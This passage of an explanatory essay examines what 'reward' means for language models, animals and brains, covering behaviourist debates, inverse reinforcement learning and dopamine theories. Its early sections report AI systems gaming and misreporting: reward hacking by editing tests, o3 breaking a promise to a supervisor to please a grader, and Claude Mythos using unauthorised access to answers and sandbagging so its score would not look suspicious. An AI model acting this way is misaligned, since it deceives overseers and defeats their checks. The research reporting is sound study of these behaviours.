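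The argument also doesn't fully match how language models learn. The learning algorithm uses the rescaled score, but the model usually receives test results, instructions and the user's replies as input, not this number. Cohen's example of a chatbot fits this better. The chatbot might treat phrases such as "perfect, that's great" as evidence of its success, and then interfere with whatever picks up the user's words. Here "reward" refers to something the model observes, which may never have been used to adjust its parameters.

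Whether an agent is outer or inner misaligned depends on which candidate we choose as the reward. If the reward is the number the camera records, an agent that guards the camera is pursuing what its training rewarded, which is outer misalignment by Ngo's behavioural definition. If the reward is the number on the box, the same agent scores badly and is inner misaligned.

### Hacking without seeking

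A model can learn reward hacks without learning to seek high grades, though these hacks are often the first evidence people cite for reward-seeking. Anders and Alex describe *reflexive* hacks, such as habitually ending a program early with an exit command, which keeps the tests from reporting a failure. Training strengthened this habit because it brought high scores, just as training strengthened running to the right in CoinRun.

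In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, where it learned to cheat, and found that it then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. According to Anders and Alex, models in the study that were trained this way still became somewhat misaligned and still hacked afterwards.

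The "reward" in this study is the grade from the automatic checks, and the study shows what happens when a model earns that grade by cheating. It doesn't follow that the model misbehaved elsewhere to get grades. Its pretraining text may associate cheating with other bad conduct, so that strengthening one strengthens the others. Inoculation prompting makes sense on this view, because cheating with permission is less closely associated with bad conduct.

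In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had come closer to giving a model a goal directed at a grader. They used invented documents to teach a model what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences. Here "reward" means the preferences of reward models as the model understands them. The result shows that a language model can pursue such a goal, but because the researchers deliberately trained the model to have it, the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

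### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for such a goal in models that nobody had deliberately given one. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

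Models often recognise that they are being tested when they are told directly what their grader wants. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward it for doing so. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. These documents described what different parties wanted but showed no AI system acting on those wishes.

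Their first attempts gave unclear results. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style $f$ and the users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

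$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users like } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The team tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

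They then examined four stages of one reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb documents better. However, the increase was small or uncertain on some sets of tasks, and all the results come from a single training run.

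In the most striking result, the model breaks a promise to its supervisor. It needs a certain tool to finish a programming task, but it gets the access rights it needs only if it promises never to use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
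| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour. It then kept its promise nine times out of ten, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so these models seem to have learned something more general than a reflex to edit tests.

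The "reward" in all these results is what the model believes a grader favours. This definition doesn't include a number, and the grader in the documents was partly fictional. The results don't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. They also don't establish that the late version of o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise both satisfied the grader and got the task done.

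One transcript comes closer to separating them. A user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late version of o3 follows the grader's rule instead of the user's request. Højmark and colleagues chose this example by hand, but on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts and reasoned about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

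### Inside the network

Since models don't always write down such reasoning, researchers have also looked for it in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues review findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward in training. The second finding is stronger because it shows that the representation contributed to the behaviour. Both findings concern representations of a grader, which need not be representations of the score that the learning algorithm uses.

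In one case, Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted the highest possible score would have submitted the perfect solution, but Mythos acted on what it expected a person to conclude from the score. The evaluation organisation METR found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents in July's Hugging Face incident seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, which is also different from wanting a high score.

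Anders and Alex suggest a way to tell some of these motives apart. They compare a model that wants a high score to a student who wants good grades but doesn't care about the entry in the register. If the teacher records a lower grade by mistake, the student can still take pride in having met the standard. If developers promise such a model full marks whatever it does, and it believes them, it has no reason to cheat, whereas a model with a reflexive hack will carry on as before. A model that wants a particular number in a computer's memory, like the agent with the camera, could believe the promise and still have a reason to guard the computer, in case somebody later changes the number.

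## Can reward be defined by its effects on behaviour without circularity?

Saying that a woman took a lollipop because it was more rewarding explains nothing if our only evidence that it was more rewarding is that she took it. Collman raised this objection to in-the-moment reward, but psychologists were arguing about it long before anyone trained a neural network. They used reward to explain how animals learn, but they could usually observe only what the animals did. Several of their definitions avoid the circularity, though not all of these are useful in arguments about inner misalignment.

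### Satisfying states of affairs

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the *law of effect*. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that led to a satisfying state, and less likely to repeat one that led to a discomforting state. Thorndike did not want the law to depend on what animals feel, so he called a state satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to attain or preserve it.

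Leo Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that this definition risked being circular. A critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it." Postman thought this was probably a little unfair, but he noted that Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to determine what satisfies animals except by watching what they learned.

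Ernest Hilgard, another psychologist, answered in 1948 that Thorndike had referred to two different observations. We can see whether a rat seeks out food, and whether it later repeats what it did just before it got the food. The law of effect connects the two and could be false. B. F. Skinner used only the second observation. He defined a *reinforcer*, the psychologists' word for a rewarding event or object, as a stimulus that strengthens the behaviour before it. Some stimuli do this and others don't, and he saw nothing circular in sorting them accordingly. His definition is simpler than Thorndike's, but it makes it harder to see how the law could be wrong.

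### A Martian watches a rat

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), Paul Meehl accepted a definition like Skinner's and tried to show that the law still has content. The definition isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because we can tell that a response has become stronger without knowing anything about reinforcers. Nor had anyone tried to prove the law by assuming it. Meehl thought people were uneasy because something always changes after an animal acts, even if only the sensations from its own muscles. If we call any such change a reinforcer whenever the animal learns, we will never find a case of learning without one.

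He considered and rejected three ways to define reinforcers without mentioning learning. Defining them by pleasure doesn't help with animals or with motives people are unaware of. Rewarding things have no obvious physical property in common. And in 1950 nobody could say what happens in the body when a drive such as hunger subsides, let alone what happens when a rat presses a lever to turn off a light.

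Meehl then imagined a Martian who knows nothing about needs or rewards and watches a rat run through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a number of runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what else happens when the rat turns right. The rat ends up nearer a green wall, nearer the North Pole and nearer a dynamo across the campus. It has twisted its body to the right, it is in a box made of knotty wood, and it finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time with other rats and discovers that only the seeds affect which way a rat turns, and that they have much less effect on a rat that has just eaten.

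So far the Martian knows only that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in hungry rats. It then tries the seeds with other behaviour and finds that they also strengthen pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. Other reinforcers work on just as wide a range of responses. Meehl's *Weak Law of Effect* states that a stimulus that strengthens one response will strengthen any response the animal can learn. He allowed for cases where a stronger tendency interferes. For example, a very hungry cat will hardly learn to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even if you feed it afterwards.

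The Weak Law doesn't follow from the definition, because a stimulus could strengthen right turns and have no effect on lever-pressing. Meehl distinguished it from the *Strong Law of Effect*, the claim that animals learn only when such a general reinforcer is present. He left open whether either law was true, since he needed only to show that an experiment could refute them.

This also makes it legitimate to explain behaviour by reward. If we already know from experiments with levers and chains that seeds are a reinforcer, we can say that the rat learned to turn right because it found seeds there. Meehl compared this to explaining a patient's symptoms by the tuberculosis bacillus. The explanation leaves out the details, but we have independent evidence of what the bacillus does.

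He drew another comparison with physics. If we define force as mass times acceleration, every acceleration involves a force by definition, but we still have to find out where forces occur. Physicists had to discover, for example, that an electric current exerts a force on a compass needle. Similarly, we can learn only by experiment that seeds are a reinforcer, even after we have defined the term.

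Meehl's answer is that we only have to measure reward independently of the behaviour we are using it to explain. For example, saying that someone works late because she finds her manager's praise rewarding is informative if we have seen praise strengthen other things she does, such as answering emails or tidying her desk. In-the-moment reward fails this test because Collman's formula assigns a new reward to each choice and implies nothing about the next choice.

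### Running for water and drinking for exercise

Meehl's Weak Law turned out to be false. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, describe experiments in which David Premack gave monkeys objects to manipulate. Access to a particular object reinforced some responses but not others. This result still supports Meehl's reply to Postman, because no experiment could have refuted an empty statement.

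In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), Premack argued that we can't say whether something is a reinforcer without specifying which responses it is supposed to reinforce. He treated the reward as an activity, such as eating, rather than an object, such as food. His rule, now called the Premack principle, is that a more frequent activity will reinforce a less frequent one. To apply it, we first let the animal do whatever it likes and record the time it spends on each activity. If children left to themselves play more than they read, we can get them to read more by making play depend on reading. Because we record the free behaviour first, we can identify the reward without relying on the change that the rule predicts.

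The rule turned out to be incomplete. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, found that the more frequent activity reinforced the other only when the arrangement held it below the level the animal would freely choose. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison built this into a condition that they called *response deprivation*. Let $I$ be the amount of one activity that the schedule requires and $C$ the amount of another that it permits in return. Let $O_i$ and $O_c$ be the amounts of the two activities when both are free. The schedule should strengthen the required activity if

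$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_i}{O_c}.$$

If the inequality holds, an animal that does no more of the required activity than usual will get less than usual of the other.

For example, suppose a rat with free access to a wheel and a water bottle runs for 10 minutes and drinks for 20 in each session. We can make drinking depend on running or running depend on drinking, and vary how much of one activity the rat must do to be allowed a minute of the other.

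| Schedule | Required ÷ permitted | Baseline ratio | What the rat earns if it does no more than usual | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 minute to drink 1 minute | 1 | 0.5 | 10 minutes' drinking instead of 20 | Runs more |
| Run 1 minute to drink 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.5 | As much as 40 minutes' drinking | Does not run more |
| Drink 1 minute to run 1 minute | 1 | 2 | As much as 20 minutes' running | Does not drink more |
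| Drink 4 minutes to run 1 minute | 4 | 2 | 5 minutes' running instead of 10 | Drinks more |

Premack usually used an exchange rate of one to one, and at that rate his rule correctly predicts that drinking reinforces running and that running does not reinforce drinking. At the other two rates, its predictions are wrong. In the last row, the rat drinks more in order to run, although it prefers drinking by Premack's measure. The rat, the water and the wheel are the same in every row, so either activity can be the reward, depending on the exchange rate.

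Experiments have produced such reversals. Timberlake and Wozny produced one in rats in 1979, using running and eating, without changing how long the rats had gone without food. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a study of schoolchildren who, when free to choose, spent far more time colouring than doing arithmetic. When the researchers limited access to arithmetic and let the children earn it by colouring, the children coloured more.

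Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan admit that the condition sometimes predicts reinforcement where none occurs and sometimes misses a change in behaviour. One reason is that people find substitutes. Someone who has to sew in order to read novels may read non-fiction instead. Another is that animals may notice a shortage only over short periods. Rats don't seem to track one across intervals much longer than 16 minutes. A schedule can also change the baseline itself, since rewarding people for an activity sometimes makes them do less of it later, when they are free to choose. These failures limit how much we can predict, but they also show that the condition isn't circular, because a circular theory couldn't make a wrong prediction.

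### Is anything a reinforcer in itself?

If running can reward drinking in the morning and drinking can reward running in the afternoon, it seems wrong to call either a reinforcer. Killeen and Jacobs made this point in 2017. They reviewed several explanations for why the same stimulus reinforces behaviour only at some times, and found none satisfactory. They wanted behaviour analysts, the psychologists who continue Skinner's approach, to include the organism in their basic unit of analysis.

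Some behaviour analysts replied that they had never thought of food as a reinforcer in itself. Whether it works as one depends on history and present circumstances, and they regard this dependence as a defining feature of their approach, which has served them well in practice. Poling, Lotfizadeh and Edwards (2017), in *Predicting Reinforcement*, agree that the function of a stimulus varies and that an adequate theory must account for this. They defend an existing concept for doing so, the *motivating operation*, an event such as going without food that changes how well a consequence works as a reinforcer.

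The replies seem right about circularity. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and chemists can still test its solubility if they specify the solvent. Meehl compared findings about particular reinforcers to the many special laws of solubility. He also tied each reinforcer to a feeding schedule from the start, so he would not have expected seeds to strongly reinforce a full rat's behaviour.

But the dispute makes it harder to speak of a person's reward function. The programmer's rule in the maze gives a door 10 points whatever the agent has been doing. On the response-deprivation account, we can't assign a fixed number to a minute's drinking, because its effect depends on how much the rat would drink anyway and on what it has to do to get the drink. We could include all this in the state, just as Turner's sugar circuit takes hunger into account, but the resulting function would be much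 more complicated than a short list of things the animal finds rewarding.

William Baum (2012) goes further in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, calling the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He proposes that food and other events that matter for survival and reproduction bring on certain kinds of behaviour, rather than strengthening whatever behaviour came before them. If he is right, even the weak claim that rewards grade an animal's behaviour needs rewording, though the animal's circumstances would still shape what it comes to do.

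### Three explanations of one choice

Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Developers hope to use that reward function to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down.

A reward function that gives 0 for every action fits any behaviour, because every policy then has a return of 0 and so is optimal. Early methods for inferring reward from behaviour avoided this answer by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

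Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which policy is best. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in one maze, as with doors and red things, we can watch the person in another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Amin and Singh with separating these two kinds of ambiguity, and add a much worse one that arises because people make mistakes.

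They describe a person by a pair. The first member is a *planner* $p$, which stands for all the person's reasoning, including biases and errors, and turns a reward function into a policy. The second is the reward function $R$. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

We see only $\pi$ and have to guess both $p$ and $R$. Suppose the woman who grew up with lollipops always chooses a lollipop over chocolate when offered both. The first three rows of the table follow Armstrong and Mindermann's construction, and the fourth is closer to how Turner and Byrnes would describe her.

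| Reward for lollipop | Reward for chocolate | How she plans | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Takes the lollipop whatever the rewards are | Lollipop |
| 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward | Lollipop |
| −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward | Lollipop |
| 1 | 2 | Takes what she expects to be best, but underrates chocolate | Lollipop |

In the first row she wants nothing, in the second she gets exactly what she wants, and in the third she always does the worst she can. Only the fourth row contains the mismatch Turner had in mind. We can pair any behaviour with any reward function in this way, because we can always invent a planner that ignores the rewards and outputs the policy we saw.

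More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that we know what the person would do in every situation. But the choice of a pair matters as soon as someone acts on it. An assistant that fills the woman's cupboard with lollipops helps her if the second row is true, achieves nothing if the first is, and harms her if the third is. An existing theorem states this in terms of *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return the assistant achieves. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that observing the person cannot rule out gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

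Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the first and third rows, even if they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, and the first three need little more than that. The first, for example, consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore rewards, and a zero. These three are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

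A description of a person's reward and planning that we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to say where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, people who thought of the last digits of their social security number changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. It also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the reasonable pair of reward and planning has a very short name.

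### What we have to assume

People regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that we can't derive them from observation alone.

The most common assumption in machine learning about how reward relates to choice is that people are *noisily rational*. They usually choose the better option, and the bigger the difference in reward, the more reliably they choose it. The formula that turns a preference model's scores into predicted choices rests on this assumption. The formula implies that the odds of choosing A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

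Suppose a different woman takes a lollipop over chocolate nine times in ten and over an apple three times in four. Dividing the first odds, 9 to 1, by the second, 3 to 1, gives odds of 3 to 1 for an apple over chocolate, so we should expect her to take the apple 75% of the time. This uses two sets of choices to predict a third, which is what Meehl asked for, and the prediction could fail.

A successful prediction confirms the pattern in the woman's choices but not her rewards, because a woman with the opposite rewards who usually picks the less rewarding option would show the same pattern. The charge of circularity is therefore a different problem from the result about planners. Postman worried that claims about reward predict nothing, while Armstrong and Mindermann show that many incompatible accounts of a person's reward can predict all of that person's behaviour equally well.

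The assumption of noisy rationality is also false, because people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every day, the method counts the result as something they like. Some researchers therefore build particular weaknesses into the planner, such as planning only a few steps ahead. A later method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. Each of these assumptions rules out many of the unwanted pairs but could be wrong about a given person.

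Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. She can lose only if Bob has the other two tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. Two reward functions that are exact opposites in this situation could explain her choice. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he will.

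If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version of the code estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code settles the question only if the variable that seems to stand for the chance of winning really does, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Neuroscientists who look for a reward signal face the same difficulty.

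### Strengthening and seeking

Inner-alignment arguments need more than a non-circular definition of reward. We want to compare what graded a person's behaviour with what the person now pursues, so we need a measure of the first that doesn't depend on the second. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't provide one, because it estimates what someone is pursuing, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. If we treated this estimate as the outer criterion, we would be comparing the learned goal with itself.

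Response deprivation has a similar drawback. On a free afternoon, the lollipop eater eats many lollipops and no chocolate. Her baseline for chocolate is zero, so no schedule can give her less than usual, and the theory predicts that chocolate won't reinforce anything she does. The theory starts from what she has learned to like, so it can't be used to work out whether her sugar circuit would have favoured something else.

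Hilgard's reading of Thorndike is more useful here because it separates what an animal seeks from what strengthens its behaviour. Suppose the woman solves puzzles on a screen and can start each one with either of two buttons. An experimenter gives her a piece of chocolate after she presses the left button and a lollipop after she presses the right one. She has told us beforehand that she would rather have lollipops. If she still presses the left button more and more often, we have found, without looking inside her head, that chocolate strengthens her behaviour more than the lollipops she seeks.

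This test has two difficulties. By the time she has drifted, she has eaten a good deal of chocolate and may well ask for it, so the measurement can remove the mismatch it was meant to detect. One could also object that she wanted the best-tasting sweet all along and was only mistaken about which one it was. The test separates the strengthening from her stated preference, but doesn't show which of these descriptions of her goal is correct.

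We also can't run this test on people who refuse the reward, such as the people in Turner's main example, who refuse an electrode. If we implanted one anyway and the person then pressed the switch all day, we would have good evidence that the stimulation strengthens pressing, but we would not know whether they had come to want the stimulation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when an AI system changes someone's behaviour with drugs or brain surgery, the new behaviour fits a person who is rationally pursuing a new reward and a person who has the old reward but can no longer act on it equally well.

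## Does the brain contain a signal that plays the role of reward?

Turner's argument about people works only if the brain contains a real counterpart to his sugar circuit; a behavioural definition of reward is not enough. The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release when, for example, an animal gets unexpected food. But according to the leading theory, dopamine signals an error in the animal's predictions. The brain has to compute that error from reward, so the reward itself must be somewhere else.

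### An error computed from reward

*Temporal-difference learning* is a standard way to learn a value function. The learner corrects each estimate at the next step instead of waiting for the end of the episode. If it goes from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and gets a reward $r$, the *temporal-difference error* is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

and the new estimate for $s$ is $V(s) + \alpha\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $\alpha$ the learning rate.

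De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Suppose the cheese has a reward of 1, nothing of interest follows it, and the mouse has so far learned to value the sound at 0.4. The error is $1 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.6$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the sound rises to 0.7, so the next piece of cheese produces an error of only 0.3. After enough repetitions the cheese produces no error at all. The sound now produces one instead, because the mouse can't tell when it will come. Without discounting, the errors are:

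| | Error at the sound | Error when the cheese is due |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained mouse, cheese arrives | 0 | 1 |
| Trained mouse, cheese arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Trained mouse, no cheese | 1 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons carry this reward prediction error. Schultz's earlier recordings in monkeys fit the proposal. The neurons fired when an untrained monkey got juice, fired at a cue once the monkey had learned that it predicted juice, and paused if the expected juice didn't come.

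The table also shows why the error can't be the reward. The trained mouse gets the same cheese as the untrained one, and $r$ is still 1, but the error is 0. At the sound, the error is 1 although the mouse has received nothing. To work out the reward from the error, we would have to know what the mouse expected:

$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

So a perfect recording of dopamine would locate the reward only if we also had the animal's value estimates.

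### Testing for an error without a list of rewards

To calculate the error, researchers have to decide how rewarding each outcome is. If they adjust those numbers until the error matches the dopamine, the old circularity returns. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean avoided this by asking what any prediction error must look like, whatever the outcomes are worth. They arrived at three conditions:

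1. If one prize produces a stronger signal than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so in every lottery that offers both.
2. If a prize produces a stronger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries offer.
3. Prizes that people knew for certain they would get all produce the same signal.

Suppose people can win or lose 5 dollars. With a 25% chance of winning, they should expect to lose 2.50 dollars on average, so a win is 7.50 dollars better than expected and a loss is 2.50 dollars worse. With a 75% chance of winning, they should expect to gain 2.50 dollars on average, so a win is 2.50 dollars better than expected and a loss is 7.50 dollars worse. By the second condition, both the win and the loss should produce a higher signal when the chance of winning is 25%.

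Robb Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Paul Glimcher tested the conditions on brain scans in 2010. Activity in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, met all three. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so it could not be a prediction error under any choice of reward values. The scans measured blood flow rather than dopamine, and many sets of reward values could fit a signal that meets the conditions. The test is therefore evidence for a prediction error, but it does not show what people find rewarding.

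*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compares dopamine with choices more directly. Animals had an equal chance of getting 0.5 or 0.8 ml of liquid from one gamble, and 0.1 or 1.2 ml from another. Both gambles average 0.65 ml, but the animals' choices implied that the second was worth more to them. A temporal-difference model that learned only from the recorded dopamine responses also gave the second a higher value.

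This provides some independence, since neural activity and choices were measured separately and could have disagreed. But inner misalignment would appear as a disagreement between the two, and here they matched.

### Looking back from the reward

Since 2022, several experiments have cast doubt on whether dopamine carries a reward prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that when an animal gets a reward, it learns by searching its memory for what came before. In their algorithm, a cue counts as a likely cause if it precedes rewards more often than expected by chance, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

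The two theories usually predict similar dopamine responses, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests in mice for which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for the error theory was strongest. Four of the tests give an idea of the results:

| Test | Prediction if dopamine carries the error | Prediction if dopamine marks events with causes worth learning | Result |
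|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water arrives at random moments, many times over | Response shrinks slightly | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| The wait since the last drop is longer than usual | Weaker response | Stronger response | Stronger |
| The delay between a sound and sugar water rises from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the sound falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar water stops following the sound | Response to the sound disappears along with the licking | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted it |

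The first result is especially hard to reconcile with the error theory. The mice had never been in an experiment before, so the first drops should have been the most surprising and produced the largest errors. A slowly acquired taste cannot explain why the response grew either, because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

A defender of the error theory can still question how the mice divide up time. The predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on what counts as a separate situation $s$, and Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every division. They reply that a theory that allows any division can't be tested. They also measured dopamine in only one region.

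A preprint from the same laboratory, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, uses the theory to explain why old habits return so easily. It distinguishes how often a reward follows the cue from how often the cue came before a reward. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{reward after cue}) = P(\text{cue before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}.$$

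Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times and gets 10 rewards, each after the tone. The probability that the tone came before a reward is 1, and the probability that a reward follows the tone is $1 \times 10/100 = 10\%$. If the rewards stop, the probability that a reward follows the tone falls to zero and the mouse stops licking. The probability that the tone came before a reward stays at 1, because the mouse can update it only when it gets a reward.

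Mice learned that sugar water followed each of two tones half of the time. One group then heard the first tone without sugar water until they stopped licking. The second group went through the same trials, but between them also heard the second tone, which was still followed by sugar water half of the time. When sugar water returned after the first tone, the first group started to lick again within a few trials. The second group relearned the tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% of them never did. When the researchers suppressed dopamine during the rewards that followed the second tone, the mice retained their memory of the first tone.

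Temporal-difference models also usually assume that each pairing of cue and reward teaches the animal something, so more pairings in an hour mean more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that this is false in mice, because the amount they learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. By that rule, a mouse rewarded every ten minutes learns ten times as much from each reward as one rewarded every minute, so after a few hours both have learned the same amount.

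The error theory still has many supporters. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* starts from it and cites a large body of recordings and experiments with artificial stimulation. It is too early to say that the theory has failed, but any argument that treats dopamine as a reward prediction error now depends on a disputed claim.

### More dopamine, less licking

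Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose instead that dopamine controls how much the animal learns from each attempt, while some other signal determines the direction of the change. In terms of the update $\alpha\delta$, dopamine would set $\alpha$ rather than carry $\delta$.

Extra dopamine would often have the same effect under both theories, because raising either the error or the learning rate strengthens the behaviour when the error is positive. The theories differ when the error is negative. Suppose a mouse does slightly worse than expected, with an error of −0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, so the strength of the behaviour changes by −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the change becomes −0.04 and the behaviour weakens faster. If it adds 0.5 to the error, the change becomes $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$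 and the behaviour grows stronger.

Coddington and colleagues tested this in thirsty mice. The mice heard a tone, and sweetened water arrived a second after it ended. Mice that had started licking before the water came were well prepared, so any surprise was usually that they did a little worse than expected. Mice that had not started licking tended to do a little better than expected. Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, just enough to roughly double the natural response. They did this for five mice only when they had licked in anticipation, and for six others only when they had not.

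The first group licked less than the second, as the learning-rate theory predicts. If dopamine simply strengthened whatever the mouse had just done, the first group should have learned to lick more. The first group's dopamine response to the tone also ended up smaller, at 0.3 compared with 2.6 in standardised units.

The groups were small, and the result reversed in four further mice, whose anticipatory licking increased when it was followed by longer and stronger stimulation. Coddington and colleagues conclude that dopamine at several times its natural level acts like an error signal as well as changing the learning rate. An electrode that drives these neurons hard may therefore do something that ordinary rewards don't, so we can't assume that it just gives a person more of the same reward as a lollipop.

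### Strengthening without reward

Some dopamine seems to strengthen behaviour whether or not that behaviour brings a reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one side after low sounds and to the other after high ones. In the front part of the striatum, dopamine matched the reward prediction error theory. In the tail of the striatum, it seemed to carry an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after a certain sound 60% of the time, and its prediction matches that rate, going left produces an error of 0.4. At 95%, the error falls to 0.05.

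As this predicts, the dopamine response in the tail shrank while the mice learned, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Dopamine there did not respond significantly to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine there as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. Yet the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation. This is clearer evidence than the test with puzzles and sweets could give that a signal can strengthen a choice without being something the animal seeks.

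A learner with only this signal would keep repeating whatever it did at first. In a computer simulation, such a system never learned the task. A system that learned from reward did learn it, and a system that used both signals learned fastest. The mice's behaviour fits the idea that the two signals have these different roles. Blocking activity in the tail made little difference early in training, but its effect grew consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

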